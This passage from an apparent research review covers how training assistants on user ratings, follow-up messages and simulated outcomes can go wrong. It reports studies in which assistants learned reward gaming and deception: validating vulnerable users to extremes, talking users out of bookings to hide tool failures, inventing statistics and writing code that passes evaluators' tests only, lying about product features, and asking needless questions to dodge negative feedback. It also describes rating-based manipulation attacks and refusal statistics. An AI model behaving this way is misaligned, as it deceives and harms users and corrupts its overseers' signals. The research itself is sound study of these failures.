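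They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped but did not solve the problem. In therapy-like conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful ones, but among those that passed, slightly more validating replies still earned better ratings. The assistant learned from these ratings to validate users to extremes that the filter would have rejected.

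In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. It told one film fan that reading subtitles at a festival could be tiring. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never realise that the assistant had discouraged them because its tool had failed. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after the developer removes one form of it.

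A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might recognise such discouragement. But the assistant might still extrapolate, because each borderline conversation may be acceptable on its own and only the pattern in the ratings is harmful.

### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

The researchers prompted the simulated susceptible users to reward validation, so the study can show what training does if such people exist, but not whether they exist or how common they are. The same small model played the assistant and most of the users, so some replies may have exploited quirks of that model that people do not share. But Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, so the results were not peculiar to Llama.

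Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority of real people. They add that the number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a tiny part of its training text. In the study of Claude, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 330,000. Few of these users would rate a response, and not all of them would reward harmful validation, but those who did could still provide many examples.

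*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) offers similar evidence about deliberate attacks. It studies attackers who can influence a model's training only by rating its replies, and suggests that larger models and datasets do not necessarily make such manipulation harder.

The reply makes a convincing case about what can happen, but it does not settle what does happen in a commercial assistant. In most of the experiments, the simulated users' approval was the only reward. Meta combined predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and those rewards might outweigh a small gain from targeting a few people. Real ratings are also noisier, and susceptible users may be hard to recognise.

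Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but so few cases cannot show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

The objection is weaker when developers themselves train on simulated users, because the simulated users' weaknesses are then part of the actual training, whether or not real people share them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite a growing body of work suggesting that training on simulated users is promising.

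### Real evaluators misled by a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence from people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each and asked people to judge the answers each gave before and after training. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

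The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, or one trained on careful judgements of similar arguments. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

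| Measure | Questions, Arena votes | Questions, careful judgements | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Errors by evaluators, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 76% | 71% | 90% |

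Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward based on careful judgements, evaluators did worse than chance. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain their errors.

The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics, selected passages that supported its answer and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program failed the evaluators' tests but passed 58% of the full set.

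Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The evidence on programs is weaker because it comes from only ten people and the increase in errors was barely statistically significant. The evaluators also worked under time limits and judged answers to questions they had not asked. A user with a week to try out a program would find more faults, but a thumbs-up given in the first minute would not reflect them.

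Williams and colleagues think these results understate how well a model could learn to mislead people from users' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. But a chatbot may have information about a user's worries, opinions and habits. Wen and colleagues, however, tested accuracy, using evaluators who had no personal stake in the answers. Their experiment confirms that training can make a model better at misleading people without making it more accurate, but it did not test whether a model can learn to single out susceptible people.

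### What later work has added

The live trials of 2025 and 2026 showed that real users' reactions can push an assistant towards pleasing them. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported whether its assistant treated susceptible users worse than others, so the evidence for the 2% result still comes from simulations. In the study of Claude, the preference model neither clearly favoured nor clearly avoided disempowering replies, which gives some reason to expect milder effects from ordinary training.

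A newer experiment drops the assumption that users reward harmful replies. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model repeatedly trained on its own output can drift away from its intended behaviour even if the training material looks harmless. In one of its tests, Qwen3 8B, a small model, plays friendly users who praise a reply's clarity or usefulness and accept refusals without objection. The assistant trains continuously on their feedback. No user asks for validation of a bad plan, so any drift towards harmful behaviour would have to come from the repeated training itself.

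## Learning from what users write and do next

Every conversation in the simulations received a rating, but most real users never give one. Many do write another message, which often shows what they thought of the last reply. Developers can also infer a judgement from what users do next, such as keeping or deleting a piece of code. Both are implicit feedback, which, unlike a thumbs-down, can include the reason for a complaint.

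### From a message to a training example

In a hypothetical example, a tenant pastes his lease into a chat and asks for a one-sentence answer on how much notice he must give. The assistant writes a long paragraph that wrongly says two months. The tenant replies that the lease requires three months and he had asked for one sentence. He adds that the tone should be casual because the answer is for his flatmate, and asks if the assistant knows a cheap removal firm.

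A developer first has to decide whether this message judges the last reply or only starts something new, and then what kind of judgement it is. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses five categories from earlier work: praise, rephrasing the request, saying that something is wrong, saying what is wrong and how to correct it, and asking for missing information. The tenant's remark about three months is a correction.

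In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) judge how widely the lesson applies by splitting a message into its parts. For each part, they ask whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have the property the user mentions.

| Part of the tenant's message | Would every valid answer have this property? | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period is three months | Yes | To get this right by default |
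| The answer should be one sentence | Yes, he had asked for it | To keep to a requested length by default |
| The tone should be casual | No, but it is compatible with the request | To use a casual tone only where it fits |
| A cheap removal firm | It is a separate request | Nothing |

Li and colleagues train two small sets of extra parameters, one for the defaults and one for determining whether an optional refinement fits the new request. Without this separation, the assistant could use the casual tone that suits one tenant's flatmate with everybody.

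The judgement then has to become something a model can train on. The simplest form is a number. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, built a reward model from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used another language model to sort follow-up messages into rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and clear satisfaction (4), and they left out messages that fitted none of these. For a new reply, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction y would be above each level, and adds the estimates up:

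R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, the reward is 2.15, close to the level for a correction. The tenant's message would label the assistant's paragraph 2, but the label would not show that the notice period is three months.

Rewriting the answer keeps that fact. In a project at Meta, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) have the model revise its reply in light of the user's message. Here the revision might read "You need to give three months' notice." Training then makes the revised reply more likely relative to the original.

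Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting and score every piece of the original reply:

A = log(probability given the user's next message / probability without it)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or no. The assistant says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that it should have stopped after the first word. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If one of them falls from 50% to 5%, its score is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. When the next message is an unrelated arithmetic problem, the scores stay close to zero, so this method needs no separate step to recognise feedback.

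### How many messages contain a judgement

Nam and colleagues at Google used a language model to classify the sentiment of messages that 372 developers sent to a coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. About 67% of the roughly 6,300 conversations had a follow-up message, while only 2% had a thumbs rating. But most of these messages were neutral. The model classified about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, so the method found a signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times the 0.6% that had a thumbs rating.

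Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative message. The two were significantly associated, but the sample is too small to estimate how often they match. In a separate check, the model's labels matched human labels 75% of the time, with higher agreement on negative messages (85%) than on positive ones (69%). The model had at first misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to extract the text the developer typed.

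Three teams that studied WildChat came to very different estimates of how common feedback is:

| Team | Method | Follow-up messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A language model sorted 10,000 messages and looked for explicit feedback | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | A language model sorted messages and also counted refinements of the request | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers read 34 conversations and also counted rephrasing and requests for missing information | 92% |

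Liu and colleagues' sample was tiny and consisted mostly of long conversations, in which users correct the assistant more often. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the teams' different definitions of dissatisfaction. For example, a user who asks for more detail may be dissatisfied with the reply or pleased enough to want more.

The teams that used language models found that only 1% to 2% of follow-up messages contain praise, whereas about 80% of the rated conversations in the study of Claude had a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback should therefore be better at finding replies that annoyed people than ones that helped them. To get more positive examples, Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as a good sign. This is reasonable when a user asks how long to bake the bread. But in the study of Claude, people who believed that someone was stalking them also built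 on each reply, so this rule would reward replies that kept their story going.

Even people can only partly judge a user's satisfaction from a transcript. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) reports on assistants that guide users through recipes and repairs. Outside annotators reading the conversations agreed with each other 80% of the time on whether the user was satisfied, but with the user's own rating only 61% of the time. Agreement between readers is therefore poor evidence that they have understood the user. The users' ratings may be erratic too, so the gap does not show whether the annotators' judgments or the users' ratings are more accurate.

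### Complaints about correct refusals, and praise for harmful answers

Some users complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. They trained one reward model with the corrections and one without, and tested both on pairs of replies in which one reply was a refusal.

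| Reward model | Prefers the refusal when the request is dangerous | Prefers the answer when the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

About 0.3% of the labels thus decided whether the reward model favoured safe behaviour. However, the corrected model also more often favoured refusing harmless requests. Peng and colleagues could not have learned from the users which complaints were unjustified. They had to take that judgement from another model, so a standard from outside the conversations determined the result.

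Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In Chatbot Arena conversations, many of the praised replies followed attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to continue.

Refusals are too rare to explain most complaints, however. In Liu and colleagues' samples, they made up less than 3% of replies, and the rate did not differ meaningfully between replies that drew complaints and those that drew praise. Most negative feedback was about answers that had failed to satisfy the user. Even so, a few wrong labels on refusals can do great damage, because they all concern the same kind of request and all push in the same direction.

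### Whether the reasons improve a model

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on what users said in their complaints helps more than using only the fact that they complained. In each of three conditions, they had GPT-4o-mini write better replies to 20,000 prompts and trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those replies. The first condition used random prompts. The second used prompts whose original reply had drawn a complaint, and the third also showed GPT-4o-mini the complaint. A further condition used KTO with only good and bad labels.

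They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions that researchers wrote, and WildBench, which consists of longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat, and higher is better:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, good or bad only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
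| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but much worse results on the hard ones, where Vicuna ended up below its untrained score. With conversations from Chatbot Arena, using the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores. On MT-Bench, it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral.

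Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow instructions less closely on WildBench, because the requests there already spell out what the user wants. They did not test this explanation. Some of the noise also came from their feedback detector, which found only 36% of the feedback messages in fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

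Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but that the usual measurements hide its benefit. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. Then they asked a large and a small model to improve the answers, giving them different amounts of simulated feedback.

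| What the model was told | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row resembles a thumbs-down. The full explanation helped both models about three times as much as the bare complaint. This is the clearest measurement of how much the reasons a thumbs-down leaves out can help, although it covers only technical errors that someone could state exactly.

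Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the error, and asked a strong language model which of the two answers was better. For the large model's answers, the judge chose the correct one only 54.6% of the time. It did worst on problems that the models could not solve without help, and tended to favour improvements in style. Such a judge has the same blind spot as the model, so researchers who rely on it may wrongly conclude that feedback is useless.

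On feedback from 1,000 real conversations, the large model addressed the user's point 70% of the time without seeing the feedback and 89% of the time after seeing it. This result is weaker evidence because the check measured whether the new answer did what the user had said, which favours answers written after seeing the feedback. The check also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations.

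The reply also doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. Their judge was also a language model, but it gave the feedback-based training higher scores on the short questions. The judge's blind spot could explain the losses on WildBench only if the blind spot is much worse on hard requests, which is plausible but unproven. And Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. Feedback can clearly help to fix the response it refers to, yet still mislead a model about what other people want. By their own estimate, only 48% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan.

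Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained one model on rewrites that used the feedback and another on rewrites made without it. When a judge who knew a user's earlier conversations assessed which reply that user would prefer, the model trained with feedback beat ChatGPT's original replies 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the model trained without it. On a general test with no particular user in mind, the scores were almost equal, at 35.2% and 34.7%. This suggests that much of what people write after a reply is about what they personally want.

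The Meta team also had to filter heavily, dropping any rewrite that a separate reward model scored below the original, along with examples of low overall quality. Training raised the score on the personal test by 23.4 points with the filter and by 2.5 without it. So most of the improvement depended on a model that had learned from other people's judgements. If that model scores flattery highly, flattering rewrites will pass the filter.

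Kleine Buening and colleagues needed less filtering, but their gains were smaller. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen for the user feedback they contained, which raised its score on a general helpfulness test from 49.3% to 51.9%. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, the score rose to 50.7%, and performance on hard mathematics and coding tasks fell slightly.

### Thanks for work that failed

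People often thank an assistant for trying. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from such messages every night. A small 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped for simulated customers, and a second model read the customers' reactions and decided which of the day's attempts to train on.

A customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, and the customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reading model gave a 92% probability that this deserved full marks. In three of five training runs, the assistant was trained on one to three such farewells on the first night. By the next day it had mostly stopped buying anything in those runs, and its scores had dropped from about 13 out of 100 before any training to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

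Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether a message is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 the model reached when it learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were wrong. Clear verdicts were rare, so the runs had only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

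Interpreting customers' replies more accurately did not help when the customers were mistaken. In a second test, the assistant worked in customer service, and the simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether it had changed a booking. The reading model correctly recognised that they were satisfied. Yet only 47 of the 232 conversations that a slightly larger assistant learned from had succeeded. This is another example of partial observability, which affects sincere written thanks as much as a thumbs-up.

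That assistant's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. When the assistant learned only from true successes, the rate still fell to 13%, so the misleading thanks were not the whole cause. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. A single polite farewell would not cause such a drop in a commercial assistant, which learns from far more conversations and usually from other rewards too.

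### Learning from actions

A user's next action can be harder to misread than a polite message. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant on live use and produces a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, the training signals include whether users keep the assistant's edits and whether they write dissatisfied follow-ups. The company reports that users kept edits 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

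The assistant also learned shortcuts for avoiding negative rewards. It produced broken commands, and it asked unnecessary questions to put off risky edits that users might undo. A kept edit is also a limited sign of quality, because the code may have a fault that nobody has found yet.

### The gaps that remain

Follow-up messages cover many more conversations than thumbs do, and users can explain in them what was wrong. They also record some regret, because a user who comes back to complain about bad advice doesn't need to click anything. But a program would have to match the remark to the right reply. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback always refers to the latest reply, and they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

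Implicit feedback would make matters worse for the runner with the sore knee. A classifier would probably label her irritated reply to the advice to rest as a complaint, and a rewriting method would replace the advice with the training plan that injured her. A method that uses only the next message would also miss her later question about rehabilitation.

Users also can't report harm they haven't noticed, and people outside the conversation don't write any messages in it. A user who thanks Claude for confirming a false belief would count as clearly satisfied. Nam and colleagues make a similar point about programmers, who may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

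Personalisation adds a further risk. Jin and colleagues summarise each user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, and in one of their methods the reward model uses this description to score replies. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, notes about users allowed an assistant to single out the 2% who rewarded harmful validation. Nobody has tested whether descriptions drawn from real conversations would have this effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and that training on individual users without further safeguards makes this weakness easier to exploit.

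### Privacy and consent

Someone who clicks a thumb has chosen to give feedback, but someone who writes "no, shorter" to an assistant may not realise that a company could train on the remark. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that learning from conversations requires transparency, consent and proper governance, but propose no specific rules.

Most of this research avoids the question by using WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Even so, Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on such data could leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work, although their descriptions of users depend on keeping a long record of what each person has said.

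Kongsilp chose small models partly for this reason. They can run and learn on the user's own phone or laptop, so the messages never have to leave it. But each model then learns from only one person's reactions. Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that training on more users gave better results, even with the same amount of data.

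## Delayed ratings, outcome measures and written standards

A developer can learn from follow-up messages only what users noticed before the conversation ended. The runner approved the training plan before her knee swelled, so nothing she typed that day could have revealed the problem. To learn from such cases, a developer can ask for ratings later, estimate what people valued from several signals, measure how users are doing, or write down in advance what a good reply must do. These approaches all reduce the influence of the user's first reaction, which raises the question of who else should decide what is good for the user.

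### Showing evaluators the outcome first

A user who rates advice straight away is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, remove this incentive by collecting hindsight ratings, which evaluators give after seeing what a reply led to. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would expose people to bad advice, so a language model simulates them. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the method's full name, has five steps:

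1. A user asks a shopping assistant about three televisions. The assistant can see all their features, but the user cannot.
2. The user buys one of them, or none.
3. A simulator that has not read the conversation works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
4. An evaluator looks at two such episodes, each with its conversation and its outcome, and chooses the better one.
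5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices, using the standard methods for pairs.

The simulator must not read the conversation, because otherwise the assistant's claims could influence it too. Let s be a possible state of the world and U(s, choice) the benefit of the user's choice in that state. A choice then has two values:

value in foresight = Σ b(s | conversation) × U(s, choice)

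value in hindsight = Σ w(s) × U(s, choice)

Here b is the probability the user gives to s after the conversation, and w is the simulator's probability. Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having the right resolution, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. An assistant convinces the user that the chance is 95%. In foresight the purchase is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but in hindsight it is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest assistant would have led the user to buy nothing, which is worth 0 either way. The false claim therefore scores higher than honesty in training on foresight, but lower in training on hindsight.

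In practice the separation is incomplete. The evaluator still reads the conversation and may reward a pleasant manner.

### Satisfaction and benefit in three advice tasks

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each user had a choice of three options that differed in price and eight features. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users, evaluators and outcomes. The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each task provided 10,000 comparisons for training.

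The researchers could calculate how much each user benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that did not meet the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,000 scored 0.67. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

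| Training method | When evaluators judged | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on pairs | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on pairs | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| With a reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

After training on immediate judgements, the assistant told one customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training on hindsight, it said none of the three had it. In the other two tasks, training on immediate judgements also raised satisfaction and lowered benefit.

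The researchers then recruited 200 people online and assigned half to each of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the assistant about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

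| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were practically equal, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate judgements, these ratings had no significant correlation with how much people benefited.

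This is good evidence that a hindsight rating can reveal harm that an immediate rating misses. But the experiment favoured the method, because participants spent no money of their own, each scenario had a clear requirement, and participants learned the truth within minutes. The carpenter with the tax letter would have to wait three months, and the runner may never find out whether a week of rest would have saved her knee.

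The effects also spread a little beyond shopping. One public test measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, and lower scores are better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before the extra training, 0.700 after training on immediate judgements, and 0.667 after training on hindsight judgements.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed simulator does limited damage because the assistant's words cannot influence the simulator's mistakes. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own small model, the benefit with a reward model fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate judgements.

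But an assistant can also benefit from errors it did not cause. If the simulator consistently overrates a certain choice, training will reward the assistant for steering people towards it. Suppose the simulator puts the carpenter's chance of a fine at 2% when it is really 20%. Ignoring the letter then seems to cost €12 on average, compared with €30 for sending the copies, so training favours reassuring the carpenter. The shopping task hardly tested this problem, since the outcome depended only on whether a product had the required feature.

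Even an accurate simulator can mislead an evaluator who sees one outcome at a time. If carpenters who ignore the letter have a 20% chance of having to pay, eight out of ten simulated carpenters who ignore it pay nothing. An evaluator who picks the cheaper outcome in each pair would choose reassurance 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reassurance would then score 1.39 points higher, even though it costs four times as much on average. The evaluator would need to see the odds and the amounts together, for instance that 20 out of 100 such carpenters paid €600.

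The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N periods, if each later period counts for γ times as much as the one before:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (best − worst) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each month is worth between 0 and 1 point to the user and counts 10% less than the month before. A lifetime is then worth at most 10 points. A comparison of two assistants at the moment of the reply can be wrong by up to 9 points. Looking ten months ahead reduces the maximum error to 3.1 points, and looking fifty months ahead reduces it to 0.05. The proof assumes that the outcomes shown are correct, but simulating four years of someone's life is much harder than checking the features of a television. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simple query may not be enough when causes and effects unfold over many stages.

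### Estimating value from several signals

A developer can also work out how much each signal it already has reveals about what people valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) developed a method for this at Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treat value as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but influences things that can. Psychologists similarly infer intelligence from answers to many questions.

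In the model, an item such as a notification is either valuable to the user (V = 1) or not (V = 0). The developer draws a diagram of how value affects each behaviour and how the behaviours depend on each other. For example, a user has to open a post before replying to it. The aim is to calculate P(V = 1 | everything the user did) and optimise for that instead of a hand-picked mixture of clicks, likes and replies.

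The data alone cannot show what "value" means, so the developer has to choose one trusted signal, called the anchor, whose link with value is known. At Twitter the anchor was a button labelled "See less often". Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. In a simple case, the other estimates then follow from one formula:

P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − P(rejected | behaviour) / c

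Here c is the share of unvalued notifications that users reject with the button. If c is 2% and users reject 0.1% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.1% / 2% = 5% of the notifications with replies were unvalued, because users reject only unvalued ones. A notification that gets a reply therefore has a 95% chance of being valued.

The formula fails if a behaviour makes rejection more likely for reasons unrelated to whether users value the notification. For example, people often open a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. If users rejected 3% of the notifications they opened, the formula would give 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which is impossible. Using a separate c for opened notifications fixes this. If users reject 8.6% of the unvalued notifications they open, the estimate becomes 1 − 3/8.6 = 0.65.

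Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of Twitter notifications, with and without this correction. They set the overall chance of value at 0.5, so an estimate below 0.5 means that the behaviour is evidence against value.

| What the user did | Estimated chance of value, without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
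| Followed a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stayed for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Without the correction, the model treated watching a video as evidence that the user disliked it. The corrected model also learned distinctions that nobody had specified. For example, a long session in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the notification had brought the user there from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if the user was already in the app.

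The main evidence for the corrected estimates is that they look sensible. Milli and colleagues describe five ways to check such a measure, including asking users why they clicked, comparing the estimates with surveys, and watching what happens after a company optimises for them. They carried out only one, which was to check whether the estimates fit together as expected. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random, which is surely too pessimistic, to estimate how often users open notifications they don't value.

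### What could anchor an assistant's ratings

A suitable anchor must depend on value whatever else the user did, be the last thing the user does with the item, and mean the same thing in every situation. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favorite" button because people also use it to bookmark posts or end conversations. Meta's hearts had the same problem because users often gave them to say goodbye.

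Thumbs ratings are little better. Crowd workers judged many of the BlenderBot messages with a thumbs-down to be good, and some users object to correct refusals. The conversations with Claude suggest that a thumbs-up is a weaker sign of value when the user has come to believe something false.

For code, a useful anchor might be whether a programmer later has to undo the assistant's change because it caused a fault. For advice, the best candidate is probably the user's considered answer, some weeks later, to a specific question such as "Looking back, would you want the same advice again?" Few users would have to answer, because the model could learn from their answers how much weight to give the common signals. If users who regretted advice had often argued with the assistant before thanking it, as the runner did, the model could learn to give such thanks less weight.

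This would make it practical to use a signal that is hard to collect, but nobody has shown that it works for a chatbot. The model would also miss whatever the anchor misses. Carpenters who escaped a fine by luck would say they wanted the same reassurance again, and the model would count their approval as value. Milli and colleagues stress that no statistical method can recover value from a product that records only clicks, so companies have to give users richer ways to respond.

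### Check-ins, surveys and tests of skill

Anthropic began asking users about their habits in July 2026, when it launched a dashboard called Reflect. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, likens it to a mix of Spotify's yearly listening summary and a phone's screen-time tool. It shows people which topics they discussed with Claude and when they used it most.

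Claude's Reflect feature occasionally shows users a question, such as what they want to keep doing alone even if Claude would be faster, according to InternetUA's *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування* (2026). Users can set quiet hours and break reminders, and can switch both off.

The question is about whether someone wants help or wants to remain capable without it, which a thumbs-up does not record. Anthropic says it does not use the dashboard's data for other purposes, so the answers help users reflect but do not become a reward signal. The dashboard excludes conversations linked to health tools and shows other sensitive ones only in general terms. This protects users' privacy but leaves out some of the conversations that matter most to their wellbeing. InternetUA says some of the dashboard's tips, such as grouping related work into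 projects, also tie users more closely to Claude.

A company can study long-term effects by comparing people instead of replies. It could give one version of an assistant to some randomly chosen users for several months and another version to the rest, then ask both groups about their wellbeing or test whether they can still find a bug without help. Such a trial could detect the junior programmer's slow loss of skill, which no single reply caused. Because it measures the combined effect of many replies, the trial can help the company choose between versions but can't identify which replies to change in training.

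The month-long trial of companion-like assistants shows that researchers can collect such measures, but detecting small effects requires many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group, or about 157,000 for a difference of 0.01. A trial that large is expensive for a university but feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and even a small effect adds up across so many people.

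Drop-out is the main threat to the results. In the Microsoft Research trial, only about half of the workers returned for the memory test three days later, and after three months more people would be missing. Suppose an assistant's advice harms 200 of 1,000 users. If 10% of the harmed users and 30% of the others answer a survey, the company receives 260 answers, 20 of which report harm. It would estimate that 7.7% of users were harmed, when the true figure is 20%. If all the harmed users left and none answered, the survey would find no harm.

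Reminders and payments can raise the response rate, but a company should also state how much the missing answers could change the result. If 60% of users respond and 10% of them report harm, the share of all users who were harmed lies between 6%, if nobody else was harmed, and 46%, if everybody else was. The company can narrow this range by following up with a small random sample of the people who did not answer.

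Follow-up questions also conflict with privacy, because a company that asks in June about advice from March has to keep a record of who received it. It could reduce the risk by showing the question inside the old conversation in the user's own account and storing the answer without the user's name. However, the answer to a question about loneliness or debt can be more sensitive than anything in the conversation, and people who distrust the company may decline to answer or may reply that all is well. Users should be able to use the assistant without taking part.

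### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

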